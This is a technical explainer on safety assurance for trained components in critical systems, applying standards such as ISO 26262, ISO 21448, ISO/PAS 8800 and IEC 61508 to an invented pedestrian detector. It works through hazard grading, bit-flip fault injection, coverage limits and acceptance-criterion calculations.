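# Safety assurance of learned components in critical systems: malfunctions, functional insufficiencies and malicious attacks

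## Three ways a learned component can cause harm

Safety assurance means showing, with evidence an outsider can check, that a system carries no more risk than people will tolerate. It matters most for critical systems, such as brakes, flight controls, infusion pumps and industrial presses, whose failure can kill or injure people or seriously damage property or the environment. Engineers have practised it for decades on hardware and hand-written software. Some critical systems now also contain components trained on data, and the older methods do not fully suit those components.

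The basic safety vocabulary comes from IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, and ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) adopts most of it unchanged. (ISO and IEC are the two main international standards bodies.) Harm means injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and safety is freedom from intolerable risk. A system can therefore be safe in this sense and still hurt someone on rare occasions. Someone has to decide how much risk may remain, and that level is called the acceptance criterion.

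A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written rules. With conventional software, engineers write code to meet each requirement and can show an assessor which requirement a given function serves. They can't do this for a trained network, because nobody wrote its individual decisions. Regulators must therefore assess the training data and validation methods as well as the software, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*. ISO/IEC warns that a model will be wrong about important cases missing from its training set, and that adding many common examples can skew it away from rare situations that do occur.

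A frozen model is a trained model whose parameters, the numbers adjusted in training, no longer change once its maker releases it. Other models keep learning in use, such as those described in ISO's (2025) draft guidance on medical devices, which go on modifying their parameters as patient data come in. ISO/IEC considers that such learning undermines the testing, because the model's behaviour gradually moves away from what the testers examined. A frozen model remains the same as the one they tested, although the streets, hospitals or runways around it may change.

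### The pedestrian detector

Suppose a car has a camera behind the windscreen and a neural network that detects pedestrians in the camera's images (the example and its figures are invented). Engineers train the network on a million road images in which people have drawn a box around every pedestrian. An algorithm adjusts the network's 10 million parameters until its boxes come close to the human ones. The engineers then fix the parameters and copy the network into every car. The network processes 30 images a second and gives each possible pedestrian a score between 0 and 1. If someone in the car's path scores 0.5 or more in three consecutive images, the car brakes.

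The operational design domain (the stated conditions in which the system has to work) is city streets at up to 60 km/h, by day and by night. At 50 km/h the car covers 13.9 metres a second. Three images take about 0.1 seconds and the brakes need another 0.2 seconds to take effect, so the car travels 4.2 metres before it starts to slow. Braking at 8 m/s² on a dry road, it then needs 13.9² / (2 × 8), or roughly 12 metres, to stop. The network therefore has to recognise a pedestrian at least 16 metres away.

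The hazards of this design are that the car may fail to brake in time for a person, or may brake hard when no one is there and a lorry is close behind. BSI, the British standards body, has published a similar worked example, for a learned component that identifies traffic signs.

### Malfunction, insufficiency, attack

A stray particle or an electrical disturbance occasionally flips a bit in a memory chip, turning a stored 0 into a 1. Suppose the network stores each parameter as a 32-bit floating-point number, and one parameter is 0.5. Flipping the last bit changes the value by about 0.00000006, which is too little to have a noticeable effect. Flipping the top bit of the exponent changes 0.5 to roughly 1.7 × 10³⁸. Sums that include this parameter can then overflow, and later layers may produce results that the processor marks as "not a number". Any test of whether such a result is at least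 0.5 comes out false, so the system does not command braking, even with a pedestrian 30 metres ahead in full daylight.

This is a malfunction, behaviour that departs from the design because of a hardware fault or a development error. A development error in the same car might be a bug that swaps the red and blue channels of the image before it reaches the network, which then receives colours unlike any in its training. ISO/IEC calls such a failure systematic, meaning that it follows deterministically from a cause and that only a change to the design, the manufacturing process or the procedures will remove it. Unlike the flipped bit, which affects one car, the swapped colours affect every car with that release.

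Suppose a woman in a dark coat pushes a pushchair across an unlit street. The car's chips all work and its code matches the design. But few of the million training images show anyone behind a pushchair at night, and her detection score stays around 0.3 until she is 10 metres away. After the 0.3-second delay, 5.8 metres remain for braking, and the car hits her at about 36 km/h. The car has a functional insufficiency, which is a gap in the specification or a limit of performance that can cause harm without any fault. The darkness together with the pushchair is the triggering condition, the circumstance that turns the insufficiency into hazardous behaviour.

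ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), usually called ISO 21448, addresses harm from functional insufficiencies. Its predecessor (ISO, 2019) gave emergency braking as a typical application.

An attack is a deliberate action by a person to make the system behave wrongly. It can come through the inputs, for example when someone wears a coat printed with a coloured pattern designed to mislead the car's pedestrian detector. To design the pattern, the attacker takes a similar detector and uses a process like training, but keeps the parameters fixed and adjusts the pattern's pixels step by step until people wearing it get low scores. A pedestrian who scores 0.9 at noon without the coat scores 0.2 with it, so the car drives on. An attack can also come through the training data, for example by adding falsified images, or through the software or hardware.

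In each of these cases the car brakes too late or not at all, so an investigator cannot determine the cause from the accident alone. Replaying the recorded images on a second car's computer would help. If the second computer detects the pedestrian, the first probably had a hardware fault. If both miss her, the cause is something all the cars share, and the investigator has to examine the design, the data and the scene.

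Even then, the categories are hard to separate. If the engineers' data requirements called for images of pushchairs at night and someone forgot to collect them, that is a development error and therefore a malfunction. If nobody thought of pushchairs, the specification was insufficient. If the images were there and the network still failed to learn from them, its performance was insufficient. The danger to the woman in the road is the same in each case, but the label depends on what the engineers wrote down beforehand, which is often rather little for a learned component.

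The distinction between insufficiency and attack is equally unclear, since the printed coat works only because the network already had a weakness. But an attacker searches for that weakness, which makes the risk harder to estimate. Engineers can measure how often memory bits flip, and they can estimate from traffic data how often people push pushchairs across dark streets. An attacker chooses when to act, and last year's count of printed coats predicts very little once someone has put the pattern online. That seems the best reason to treat attacks separately, even where the weakness in the network is the same. A coat that its wearer bought to confuse shop cameras, with no thought of cars, is hard to place in either category.

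An integrity level sets how rigorous a function's development must be, according to the harm a failure could do. IEC 61508 has safety integrity levels from SIL 1 to SIL 4, the strictest. Cars have automotive safety integrity levels from ASIL A to ASIL D, the strictest, and engineers derive the level from how badly an accident could injure people, how often the car is in the relevant situation, and how easily the driver could still prevent the harm. Aviation's levels run from DAL E, for functions whose failure has no effect on safety, to DAL A, the strictest, for functions whose failure could destroy the aircraft. We assume ASIL B for the pedestrian detector, because a missed pedestrian may die but the driver can still brake. The level governs the development process and the protection against faults, so a detector that satisfies every ASIL B requirement may still give the pushchair a score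 of 0.3. ISO 21448 uses acceptance criteria instead of integrity levels.

### Standards, rules and the people who judge

Standards bodies such as ISO bring together engineers, mostly from industry, to write standards, which are not binding by themselves. Legislators make binding rules, which often specify only the result to achieve. An authority then accepts certain methods, called means of compliance, as ways to show that an applicant meets a rule. A certifier judges the evidence for a particular product.

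European aviation keeps these layers separate. The European Parliament and the Council adopt a binding basic regulation, and the Commission adopts binding implementing rules under it. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) then publishes optional methods for complying with them. According to EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance (AMC) and Alternative Means of Compliance (AltMoC)*, a company that follows such a method is presumed to comply with the law, and the competent authorities must recognise it as complying. A company that uses its own method loses this presumption and must prove that it complies.

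On 18 November 2026 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepted a set of standards from ASTM, a private standards organisation, as a means of compliance for 65 sections of Part 23, its rules for smaller aeroplanes (AVweb, *FAA Accepts Updated Part 23 Certification Standards*). The FAA reviewed the standards item by item. Its list, *Part 23 Accepted Means of Compliance Based on ASTM Consensus Standards* (2026), accepts many of them unchanged, including those on fuel storage and aircraft performance. In a guide to electrical loads, the FAA replaced "should" with "must" throughout. In the standard on systems and equipment, it rejected a long series of tables that set which requirements apply to which aircraft, and kept that decision for itself.

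According to a footnote on every page of the list, the accepted methods are for traditional aeroplanes, and a novel design needs a fresh evaluation and perhaps a modified method. A neural network in a flight control system would very probably count as novel, so its maker could not rely on the list alone.

In aviation, the authority usually acts as certifier too. In general industry, independent assessors such as the TÜVs, the German inspection organisations, often do the job by examining components against IEC 61508. Gofore's *Understanding IEC 61508* (2025) notes that this standard is not harmonised under any EU directive. A certificate against it may therefore persuade a buyer without giving its holder a presumption that the product meets EU law. Similarly, a carmaker can follow every ISO text on the pedestrian detector and still need to satisfy each market's vehicle rules.

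### Which standard governs which cause

The table lists the governing published standard for each cause in four sectors. A blank cell means the sector has no published standard for that cause.

| Sector | Malfunction | Functional insufficiency | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road vehicles | ISO 26262 | ISO 21448 | ISO/SAE 21434 |
| Aviation | DO-178C, DO-254 | | DO-326/ED-202 |
| General industry | IEC 61508 | | IEC 62443 |
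| Medical devices | IEC 62304 | ISO 14971 | IEC 81001-5-1 |

The standards in the malfunction column were written for conventional engineering and deal with faults and development errors in electronics and software. In aviation, DO-178C covers software and DO-254 covers electronic hardware. Attacks have a separate column because some of the other standards explicitly exclude them. The scope of IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), the third edition of IEC 61508's first part, excludes requirements on malevolent action beyond the hazard and risk analysis and refers readers to IEC 62443 for the rest. ISO 21448 leaves out deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use.

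Only the road sector has a standard made specifically for functional insufficiencies. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), or ISO/PAS 8800, adapts two of the sector's standards to learned components, tailoring ISO 26262 for malfunctions and extending ISO 21448 for insufficiencies. ISO registered the first part of a full ISO 8800 series as a new project on 7 October 2026, according to the entry for ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety*.

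The medical entry in the middle column differs from the others because ISO 14971 is a general risk management standard. It covers every hazard a device may present, whatever the cause, so it applies to a learned component that works as built but misreads a scan. In June 2026, ISO published guidance on applying the standard to machine learning, ISO/TS 24971-2 (ISO, 2026). According to BSI's summary, the risks in the guidance include biased training data, drift and cybersecurity.

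Aviation's cell is blank, but a committee has been working since 2019 on joint guidelines for aircraft equipment that uses machine learning. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the aerospace standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE, describes them. In August 2025 the guidelines were still in draft, and the committee was aiming for June 2026. EUROCAE lists the supporting information as due in June 2027.

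For general industry, the 2024 ISO/IEC report gives guidance, and a specification in development, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will set requirements. According to the project description in *Artificial intelligence*, from the German standards body DIN, the specification covers both AI inside a safety function and conventional safety functions that guard an AI system. A draft of the new edition of IEC 61508 at BSI allows algorithms of "software technology class II" only in combination with ISO/IEC TS 22440. These are roughly the algorithms for which existing safety standards do not suffice on their own. Voting on the new edition closed on 13 November 2026, while the part of ISO/IEC TS 22440 with application examples was still a committee draft in April.

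Every row has an entry in the attack column, but the standards listed there were developed mainly for intrusion into computers and networks. In aviation, EUROCAE describes the threat as "intentional unauthorized electronic interaction", a phrase that fits a hacked data link more readily than a pattern painted on a runway. ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, has since issued EN 304 223, a security standard for AI itself. According to Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI* (2026), it covers deep neural networks in any sector, sets out 13 principles from design to end of life, and addresses risks that include the poisoning of training data.

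## Malfunctions: functional safety standards applied to trained networks

Functional safety is the branch of engineering that deals with malfunctions in protective functions, such as a car's emergency braking or the light curtain that stops an industrial press when someone reaches in. Its main standards, IEC 61508 for industry in general and ISO 26262 for cars, distinguish malfunctions caused by hardware wearing out from those caused by human mistakes, such as programming errors. Engineers can measure how often the first kind occurs, but not the second.

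A chip may fail from heat, age or a stray particle. Nobody can predict when a particular chip will fail, but the failure rate across many thousands of chips is steady enough to measure. IEC 61508 therefore sets numerical targets for these random failures. For a function that works continuously, the limit is one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours at SIL 1 and one per 100 million hours at SIL 4.

Systematic failures, such as the swapped colours, have no such rate, because the same inputs produce the same wrong result in every copy. For these failures, IEC 61508 recommends development techniques instead of setting a numerical target. The techniques include code reviews and particular kinds of tests, and the recommendations get stronger as the SIL rises. An assessor then infers from a careful process that few errors remain. This inference is based on decades of experience with hand-written software.

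### The integrity level of the pedestrian detector

ISO 26262 applies the same logic to cars. Engineers determine the ASIL for each hazard by grading three factors: severity from S1 to S3, exposure from E1 to E4 and controllability from C1 (easy) to C3. The table lists the grades for the pedestrian detector's two hazards.

| Hazard | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
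| The car does not brake for a pedestrian | S3: may be fatal | E3: people cross close ahead for 1–10% of driving time | C2: 90–99% of drivers brake in time themselves | ASIL B |
| The car brakes hard for nothing, with a lorry close behind | S2: severe injuries, survival probable | E3: a vehicle follows too closely for 1–10% of driving time | C3: fewer than 90% of lorry drivers stop in time | ASIL B |

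The standard's lookup table gives the same result as adding the three digits. A sum of 7 means ASIL A, 8 means B, 9 means C and 10 means D. Below 7, ordinary quality management is enough. Each hazard's digits add up to 8, so both are ASIL B, as assumed earlier. The ratings are judgements, though, and a second team might decide that people cross close ahead during more than 10% of city driving, which would make the first hazard ASIL C.

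At ASIL B, ISO 26262 recommends that random hardware faults cause the function to fail less than once in 10 million hours. If a million cars each drive 300 hours a year, up to 30 such failures would be expected each year. Most would injure nobody, because a pedestrian would also have to be in the car's path and the driver would have to fail to notice.

### Requirements that lead nowhere

Under ISO 26262, engineers turn a vehicle-level hazard into a safety requirement, then divide it among subsystems and software units until each unit is small enough for a programmer to write. Testers check every unit against its requirement and work back up to the whole vehicle. exida (2025), a company that assesses safety software, lists the checks involved, which include two-way tracing between requirements and code, reviews, static analysis, unit tests, branch tests and code coverage.

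In the pedestrian detector, this chain ends just below the top requirement because nobody wrote the 10 million parameters. Each parameter has its value only because that value, together with all the others, reduced the error on a million images.

*Why ISO/PAS 8800 is pivotal across all technology sectors including aerospace* (Joyce, Ghahremani et al., 2025) traces the problem to requirements. Conventional design, coding and testing all work from specified requirements, while confidence in a trained model depends heavily on testing alone. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 report on AI and functional safety, similarly explains that choosing the training data takes the place of writing a specification, so what the engineers wanted is only implicit in the data. In the report's example, a network has to detect all pedestrians on the road, so somebody has to define every form a pedestrian can take, including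 a person in a wheelchair.

Engineers can still set requirements for the network as a whole. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, requires a traffic-sign network to detect stop signs in 95% of frames when the sign is within 80 metres. A tester can check this requirement, but it covers only the network's overall behaviour, not its internal parts. It also presupposes that someone has derived the 95% from the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), ISO/PAS 8800 takes this derivation for granted, although none exists for cars that drive themselves and hand back control on request.

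Trained networks are also harder to repair. In conventional software, engineers usually design the measure against one hazard so that it doesn't interfere with the others, and they can test it separately. If the carmaker adds 20,000 night images of pushchairs to the training set and retrains the network, all 10 million parameters may change. The new network may recognise the woman with the pushchair at 20 metres but be worse at recognising children in raincoats, so the engineers can't use the earlier test results as evidence and have to repeat the tests.

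### Why full coverage proves nothing

Code coverage requirements also fail to serve their purpose for trained networks, even though the networks meet them. Coverage measures how much of the code the tests have executed. DO-178C, the aviation guidance for software, sets stricter coverage requirements at higher assurance levels. At DAL C, the tests must execute every statement. At DAL B, they must also make every decision come out both true and false. At DAL A, they must also show that each condition inside a decision can change the outcome by itself. The tests come from the requirements, so a statement that no test reaches points to a missing requirement, a missing test or code without a purpose.

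The program that runs a trained network, called inference code, consists mostly of loops that multiply, add and replace negative results with zero. One photograph of an empty street runs all of these loops. The only decision that depends on the image is whether a result is negative. This decision has a single condition, and the millions of results for one photograph include both negative and non-negative values. One test image with no pedestrians in it therefore achieves full coverage, even by the DAL A measure.

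Measuring test coverage by neurons instead of statements hardly helps, since every neuron computes a value for every image. Counting only neurons whose value exceeds some threshold is stricter, but a neuron can exceed it for the wrong reason. According to ISO/IEC, coverage is more useful for hand-written code because the code's structure corresponds to some degree to the structure of the problem, so a tester who has covered the code has also covered much of the problem. Most models trained on data lack this correspondence.

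DO-178C's traceability rules have the same problem with trained networks. They require low-level requirements so detailed that a programmer can write the code from them without further information. An avionics company could write ten million requirements such as "multiply this input by 0.5" and trace every parameter to one of them. That would satisfy the wording, but no reviewer could tell from the list whether the network recognises a runway. This is one reason aviation guidance limits the integrity level of learned components.

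*Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262* (2019) cites an analysis which found that developers could apply or adapt for machine learning 70% of the techniques that ISO 26262 highly recommends for software units. The percentage alone doesn't show how much of the standard's method carries over, because it counts every technique equally, and the techniques that link code to its purpose matter more than most.

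### Code, tools and memory

Much of the pedestrian detector is conventional engineering, to which the existing standards still apply. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) explains that ISO/PAS 8800 covers the AI model and the AI system as a whole, and leaves components inside that system that are not models to ISO 26262. In the example car, ISO 26262 therefore covers the code that resizes camera images, the rule about three consecutive images, and the bug that swaps red and blue, which an ordinary unit test would probably catch. For the other malfunctions, Hawkins quotes the rule that developers must fulfil ISO 26262 for random hardware faults and "classic systematic faults". ISO/PAS 8800 adds its own causal model for errors that have neither cause.

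The tools used to build a network can also introduce errors. Engineers train the network with a framework such as TensorFlow, then use a converter to translate it into a form that runs on the car's processor. A fault in the framework could make training worse without stopping it, and a fault in the converter could round parameters wrongly. Under ISO 26262's existing procedure for tools, engineers assess whether a fault in the tool could put an error into the product or hide one, and how likely they are to notice. ISO/IEC considers it difficult for developers to use certified tools for training because they rely on off-the-shelf software, but notes that TensorRT, which converts trained models for use, has a certificate.

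Clause 15 of ISO/PAS 8800 covers confidence in training frameworks and other tools, and its Annex C analyses the gaps in ISO 26262 for machine learning. The specification gives no specific guidelines for tools that themselves use AI, according to ISO, so a carmaker whose labelling software draws bounding boxes automatically must justify using that software in some other way. *Safe AI Compliance in CI/CD for Software-Defined Vehicles* (Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld, 2026) reports interviews with twelve people from industry and research. Some knew ISO/PAS 8800 personally, but their organisations largely lacked formal arrangements for following it.

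Hardware faults are the part of the problem to which existing numerical requirements still apply. ISO/IEC regards reliable hardware as equally important for AI and for other software, and refers developers to the lists of faults in IEC 61508 and ISO 26262. It also cites research that found deep networks not very vulnerable to flipped bits. This is plausible because most flips change a parameter very little, as when the last bit of a parameter of 0.5 flips. But even a small share of harmful flips can be too high to meet an integrity level.

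Engineers can find the share by fault injection, which means inserting artificial faults, usually a bit stuck at 0 or 1 or a flipped bit, and observing the result. Skoglund and colleagues used it to test a network that estimates how much charge is left in an electric car's battery. They treated the network as a sensor and simulated sensor failures from ISO 26262, such as a constant offset or a signal stuck at a plausible value. They considered an estimate that is too low the worst case, because the car may then overcharge the battery until it releases gas into the cabin. They injected the faults into the network's inputs, so their test covers bad measurements but not damaged parameters. For hardware damage, ISO/IEC suggests injecting faults into individual parameters.

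Such a test of the pedestrian detector might go as follows (the figures are again invented). The detector's ten million 32-bit parameters occupy 320 megabits of memory. If each megabit suffers 100 flips in a billion hours, each car's memory suffers 32,000 in that time. The engineers flip 3,200 randomly chosen bits, one at a time, and replay a set of recorded pedestrian encounters after each flip. About 100 of the flips hit the top bit of the exponent, where the damage is greatest, and 80 flips cause the car to miss a pedestrian. The network therefore tolerates 97.5% of the flips, but the other 2.5% amount to 800 dangerous failures in a billion hours. That is eight times the 100 allowed by the ASIL B target of one in 10 million hours, and it excludes failures of the camera, the processor and the brake controller.

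A flipped parameter also affects every image until the computer loads the parameters again, which may not happen until the next time someone starts the car. If a particle instead disturbs an intermediate result, the output is wrong for only one image, and restarting the count of three images adds a delay of at most 0.1 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 1.4 metres.

Long-established techniques can protect against these faults. Memory with error-correcting codes stores extra check bits and repairs any single flip in a word. The computer can also calculate a checksum over all the parameters every few seconds, compare it with the factory value and reload the parameters if the two differ. A fixed checksum works well for a frozen model, where any change must be a fault, but not for a model that keeps learning in the car, because it changes its own parameters. Storing each parameter as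 an 8-bit integer limits the damage from a flip. If the integers cover the range from −1 to 1, a single flip changes a parameter by at most 1, so it cannot turn 0.5 into 10³⁸.

### Technology classes and usage levels

ISO/IEC TR 5469 sorts AI technology into three classes by how far existing functional safety standards cover it. Developers can build and review Class I technology with those standards. For Class II, the standards are not enough, but developers can identify additional methods that reduce the risk sufficiently. For Class III, no such methods are known.

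ISO/IEC classifies each element of a product separately. The C++ libraries underneath a neural network are in Class I, while the deep learning model on top is in Class II or III. A model trained on data can also be Class I if engineers can understand and verify its parameters. For example, a formula that predicts braking distance from speed and road temperature could qualify, since it has three or four parameters that an engineer can check against physics.

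The usage level describes what the AI does. The table applies ISO/IEC's six levels to the example car.

| Level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety-relevant system, able to decide automatically | The pedestrian detector |
| A2 | Part of such a system, without automatic decisions | A network that reports a dirty camera lens |
| B1 | Used only in development, where the resulting function can decide automatically | A tool that generates the brake controller's code |
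| B2 | Used only in development, where the function cannot decide automatically | A tool that helps to design a warning light |
| C | Outside the safety function, but with an indirect effect on it | A route planner that avoids crowded streets, so that the car needs emergency braking less often |
| D | No effect on the safety function, because of strict separation | A voice assistant on a separate computer |

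The existing risk reduction concepts apply to all classes at Level D and to Class I technology at every level. At Levels A1 to C, a Class II element needs those concepts plus further requirements suited to its use. For a Class III element at the same levels, ISO/IEC knew of no adequate set of requirements in 2024. Levels A1 to C also allow only models trained during development, so a model that learns during operation can qualify only for Level D.

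The pedestrian detector is at Level A1 and its network can't be Class I, so the remaining question is whether its makers can justify Class II. For that, ISO/IEC proposes a procedure called the three-stage realisation principle. The stages are acquiring data, inducing knowledge from the data (which includes training) and processing inputs to produce outputs. For each stage, developers choose the properties they want, break them down into topics, find methods for each topic and derive acceptance criteria from the methods. A criterion might be a limit on the network's estimated uncertainty. Finally, developers have to argue that the criteria together are consistent with a general risk principle, such as keeping risk as low as reasonably practicable.

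ISO/IEC works through part of an example close to the pedestrian detector, a camera network in a car. The properties it lists include specifiability (how to specify what a pedestrian looks like in an image), generalisation, and domain shift (whether the network still operates on the kind of data it learned from). For specifiability at the training stage, developers specify how many images they need and from which weather and regions. They also set a labelling policy, for instance that two people label each image independently and a third labels a random 10%, which would be 100,000 of the example car's million images.

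ISO/IEC then assigns the camera network to Class II, because developers can still identify methods for each property. This seems the weakest step in the scheme. The definition of Class II requires methods that "achieve the necessary risk reduction", but the example lists measures, such as the coverage of the data and the quality of the labels, without giving acceptable values for them. It also analyses only one property at one stage. Two assessors could disagree on whether the same detector is Class II or III, and the document provides no way to resolve the disagreement.

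### Prohibitions and the next specification

ISO/IEC observes that some functional safety standards explicitly forbid AI, but does not list them. The best-known restriction, in Part 3 of IEC 61508 (2010 edition), is milder than a ban. The software architecture table in Annex A marks "artificial intelligence – fault correction" as "not recommended" from SIL 2 upwards, which means that a developer who uses the technique must give reasons and agree them with the assessor. The entry is about software that uses AI to correct faults, so it is debatable whether it applies to a network that detects pedestrians. ISO/IEC reported in 2024 that the entry was under review for later editions.

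ISO/IEC TR 5469 is a technical report, so it contains no requirements to certify against. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will contain them. The successor began as a single document, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Requirements*, but the register lists that project as deleted in May 2024, and a three-part series has replaced it. Part 1 contains the requirements, and DIN describes it as for use with the functional safety standards, not in place of them. Part 2 gives guidance, including on how security threats can affect safety. According to BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*, a joint group of AI and functional safety specialists is writing the series.

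ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* contains examples of application. The comment period on its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026. The drafters then have to address the comments, and members have to approve a final text, before ISO and IEC can publish it.

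## Functional insufficiencies: harm without a fault

ISO 26262 assumes that a car's intended function is safe and deals with faults that make the car depart from it. The car that hit the woman with the pushchair had no such fault, so her accident falls under ISO 21448. That standard covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which ISO (2022) defines as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards due to functional insufficiencies.

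The standard applies to functions that rely on complex sensors and algorithms to perceive the car's surroundings, from emergency braking to full self-driving. It excludes functions with long-established test methods, such as airbags and stability control.

### Specification and performance

A specification is insufficient when it is wrong or incomplete in a way that can lead to hazardous behaviour. ISO's example is a car that cannot process an uncommon road sign because the specification omits the sign. A performance insufficiency is a technical limit, such as a sensor's short range.

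The engineers calculated that at 50 km/h the pedestrian detector has to recognise a pedestrian at least 16 metres away. Suppose they specify 16 metres for the whole operational design domain, which extends to 60 km/h. At that speed the car covers 5 metres before it starts to slow and needs another 17.4 metres to stop. A network that recognises every pedestrian at exactly 16 metres would meet its specification, but the car would still hit someone at about 36 km/h. More training would not help, because the target distance is wrong. If the specification instead demands 23 metres and the network recognises the woman with the pushchair only at 10, the specification is adequate but the network's performance is insufficient.

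When a car misses an object, the triggering condition includes both the object and the circumstances that hid it, such as bad weather or an unusual appearance (*STEAM & MoSAFE*, 2023). In the example, the triggering condition therefore includes the woman and her dark coat as well as the pushchair and the darkness. A single street lamp might have prevented the accident.

ISO 21448 also covers foreseeable misuse. A driver who switches on a motorway function in a city can directly trigger hazardous behaviour. A driver who stops watching the road because the car brakes by itself does not cause the detector to miss someone, but is not ready to brake if it does. ISO calls this indirect misuse, and also treats a system's inability to detect or prevent it as an insufficiency.

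### The steps of the method

Engineers first describe the function, its design and its known limits. They then identify hazards and grade their severity and controllability, much as they would under ISO 26262. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) points out that exposure is not considered at this stage. If someone could get hurt and the situation is not controllable in general, the engineers must set an acceptance criterion for the remaining risk.

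Next, the engineers search for insufficiencies and triggering conditions. For the pedestrian detector, these might include glare from oncoming headlamps, rain on the windscreen, people half hidden by parked cars, and people pushing or carrying large objects. The engineers estimate whether the car's response to each is acceptable. If it isn't, they change the system, restrict the function, hand control to the driver or take measures against misuse.

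The carmaker could change the system by adding an infrared camera or by training the detector on another 20,000 night images of pushchairs. Restricting the function is cheaper. At 35 km/h the car stops within 9 metres, so recognising the pushchair at 10 metres would be enough, and the carmaker could declare that the detector works at night only up to that speed. This does less for emergency braking, because the driver may still be travelling at 50 km/h.

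Once the design seems good enough, the engineers plan how to show that it meets the acceptance criterion. They test known scenarios, look for unknown ones, and decide whether to recommend release. After release, they watch for new problems. At any stage they may have to return to an earlier one, because a newly found triggering condition may reveal a new hazard.

ISO 21448 sorts scenarios into four areas by whether the engineers know them and whether they are hazardous. The table gives an example of each for the pedestrian detector.

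| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | An adult crosses at noon and scores 0.9 | A woman pushes a pushchair across an unlit street, and the engineers know that the detector recognises her too late |
| **Unknown** | A man carries a ladder across the road; nobody has tested this, but the detector would recognise him | The same woman with the pushchair, before any engineer has thought of her |

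The aim is to shrink both hazardous areas. When a test driver discovers the pushchair problem, the scenario moves from unknown to known, and after successful retraining it moves to the top left. Engineers can recreate known hazardous scenarios repeatedly on a test track, but they depend on long drives and varied simulations to find unknown ones. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026) describes a framework in which one language model generates scenarios and a second critiques their realism. The framework then simulates the revised scenarios and groups the results to find triggering conditions. Such tools can move scenarios out of the unknown area faster, but nobody can count how many remain.

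### From tolerated harm to 1 in 100,000

An acceptance criterion can be a number, such as a maximum accident rate per kilometre, or a qualitative principle. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) notes that ISO 21448 permits both but heavily promotes numerical criteria. Four principles for choosing the number recur in the literature. The new system must be at least as good overall as existing ones (GAMAB, from the French), its benefits must outweigh the risks it adds (positive risk balance), its risk must be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), or it must add very little to the death rate people already face (minimum endogenous mortality). These principles can lead to different numbers for the same car, and choosing among them is more a social judgement than an engineering one.

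Suppose the carmaker tolerates, per 10 million hours of driving, one night-time collision in which the detector should have triggered the brakes but did not. At the cautious end of C2, the controllability grade assumed earlier, one driver in ten fails to brake in time, so the detector is allowed one hazardous miss per million hours.

To turn this rate into a requirement on the detector, the engineers need to know how often it faces the situation. Suppose a car has 0.1 relevant night-time encounters per hour, or one every ten hours, in which a pedestrian is in its path in the dark and someone or something has to brake. Then:

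tolerated miss rate ÷ encounter rate = 10⁻⁶ per hour ÷ 0.1 per hour = 10⁻⁵

The detector may miss at most 1 encounter in 100,000. A million cars that each drive 300 hours a year have 30 million such encounters, so the carmaker accepts up to 300 misses and 30 collisions a year. The tolerated number of misses per hour is ten times the ASIL B target for random hardware failures.

Both assumptions behind the requirement can be wrong. If drivers come to trust the system and only half of them brake in time, the same detector leads to 150 collisions a year instead of 30. Delivery drivers working at night in a district full of bars might have one encounter an hour, which would lower the tolerated share of misses to one in a million. ISO notes that validation targets depend on the market and the operating scenarios.

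A validation target is the value a test has to reach to support the claim that the system meets the acceptance criterion, for instance no hazardous behaviour in an endurance run of a given number of hours. *Strategies to Define Reasonable Acceptance Criteria and Validation Targets for SOTIF Assurance* describes it as the effort, in hours or mileage, needed to show that the system meets the criterion. The 1-in-100,000 requirement lies between the criterion and the test. Engineers call such a figure for one part of the car a performance target. The next section covers the statistical question of how many encounters they need to check it.

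An average miss rate over all encounters can hide a dangerous gap in detection. Suppose 1 night-time encounter in 1,000 involves a pushchair. A detector that misses every pushchair but detects everyone else has a miss rate of only 0.1%, yet that is 100 misses in 100,000 encounters, a hundred times the limit. To meet the limit, it could miss at most 1 pushchair in 100, even if it detected everyone else.

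Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, tested whether a limit on wrong detections that is met in one condition still holds in another. Their detector finds cars in data from lidar, a laser scanner, and discards detections when it is too uncertain. They chose the uncertainty cut-off to meet the limit on one set of recordings, then applied it unchanged to other conditions. When they counted each frame as a separate piece of evidence, the limit no longer held after some transfers from near to far objects and from clear weather to rain. But frames from the same drive resemble each other, and when Patel and Jung counted whole recorded sequences instead, their two public datasets were too small to show whether the limit held.

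Their study also shows that a target covering only one hazard can mislead. A detector that rejects nearly everything makes few false detections, so Patel and Jung report how many correct detections remain as well. The pedestrian detector likewise needs limits on both false braking and misses, since raising the score threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 would reduce false braking in front of the lorry but make the detector more likely to miss the pushchair.

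### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds

ISO 21448 covers the whole car and gives comparatively little detail on how a trained model comes to be inadequate. According to ISO, ISO/PAS 8800:2024 covers the risk from AI elements' "output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors" in series production vehicles other than mopeds. It also covers some AI that ISO 21448 leaves out, such as a network that optimises an engine controller without observing the road. Hazard analysis remains in the vehicle-level standards, so the AI team takes the 1-in-100,000 requirement from that analysis.

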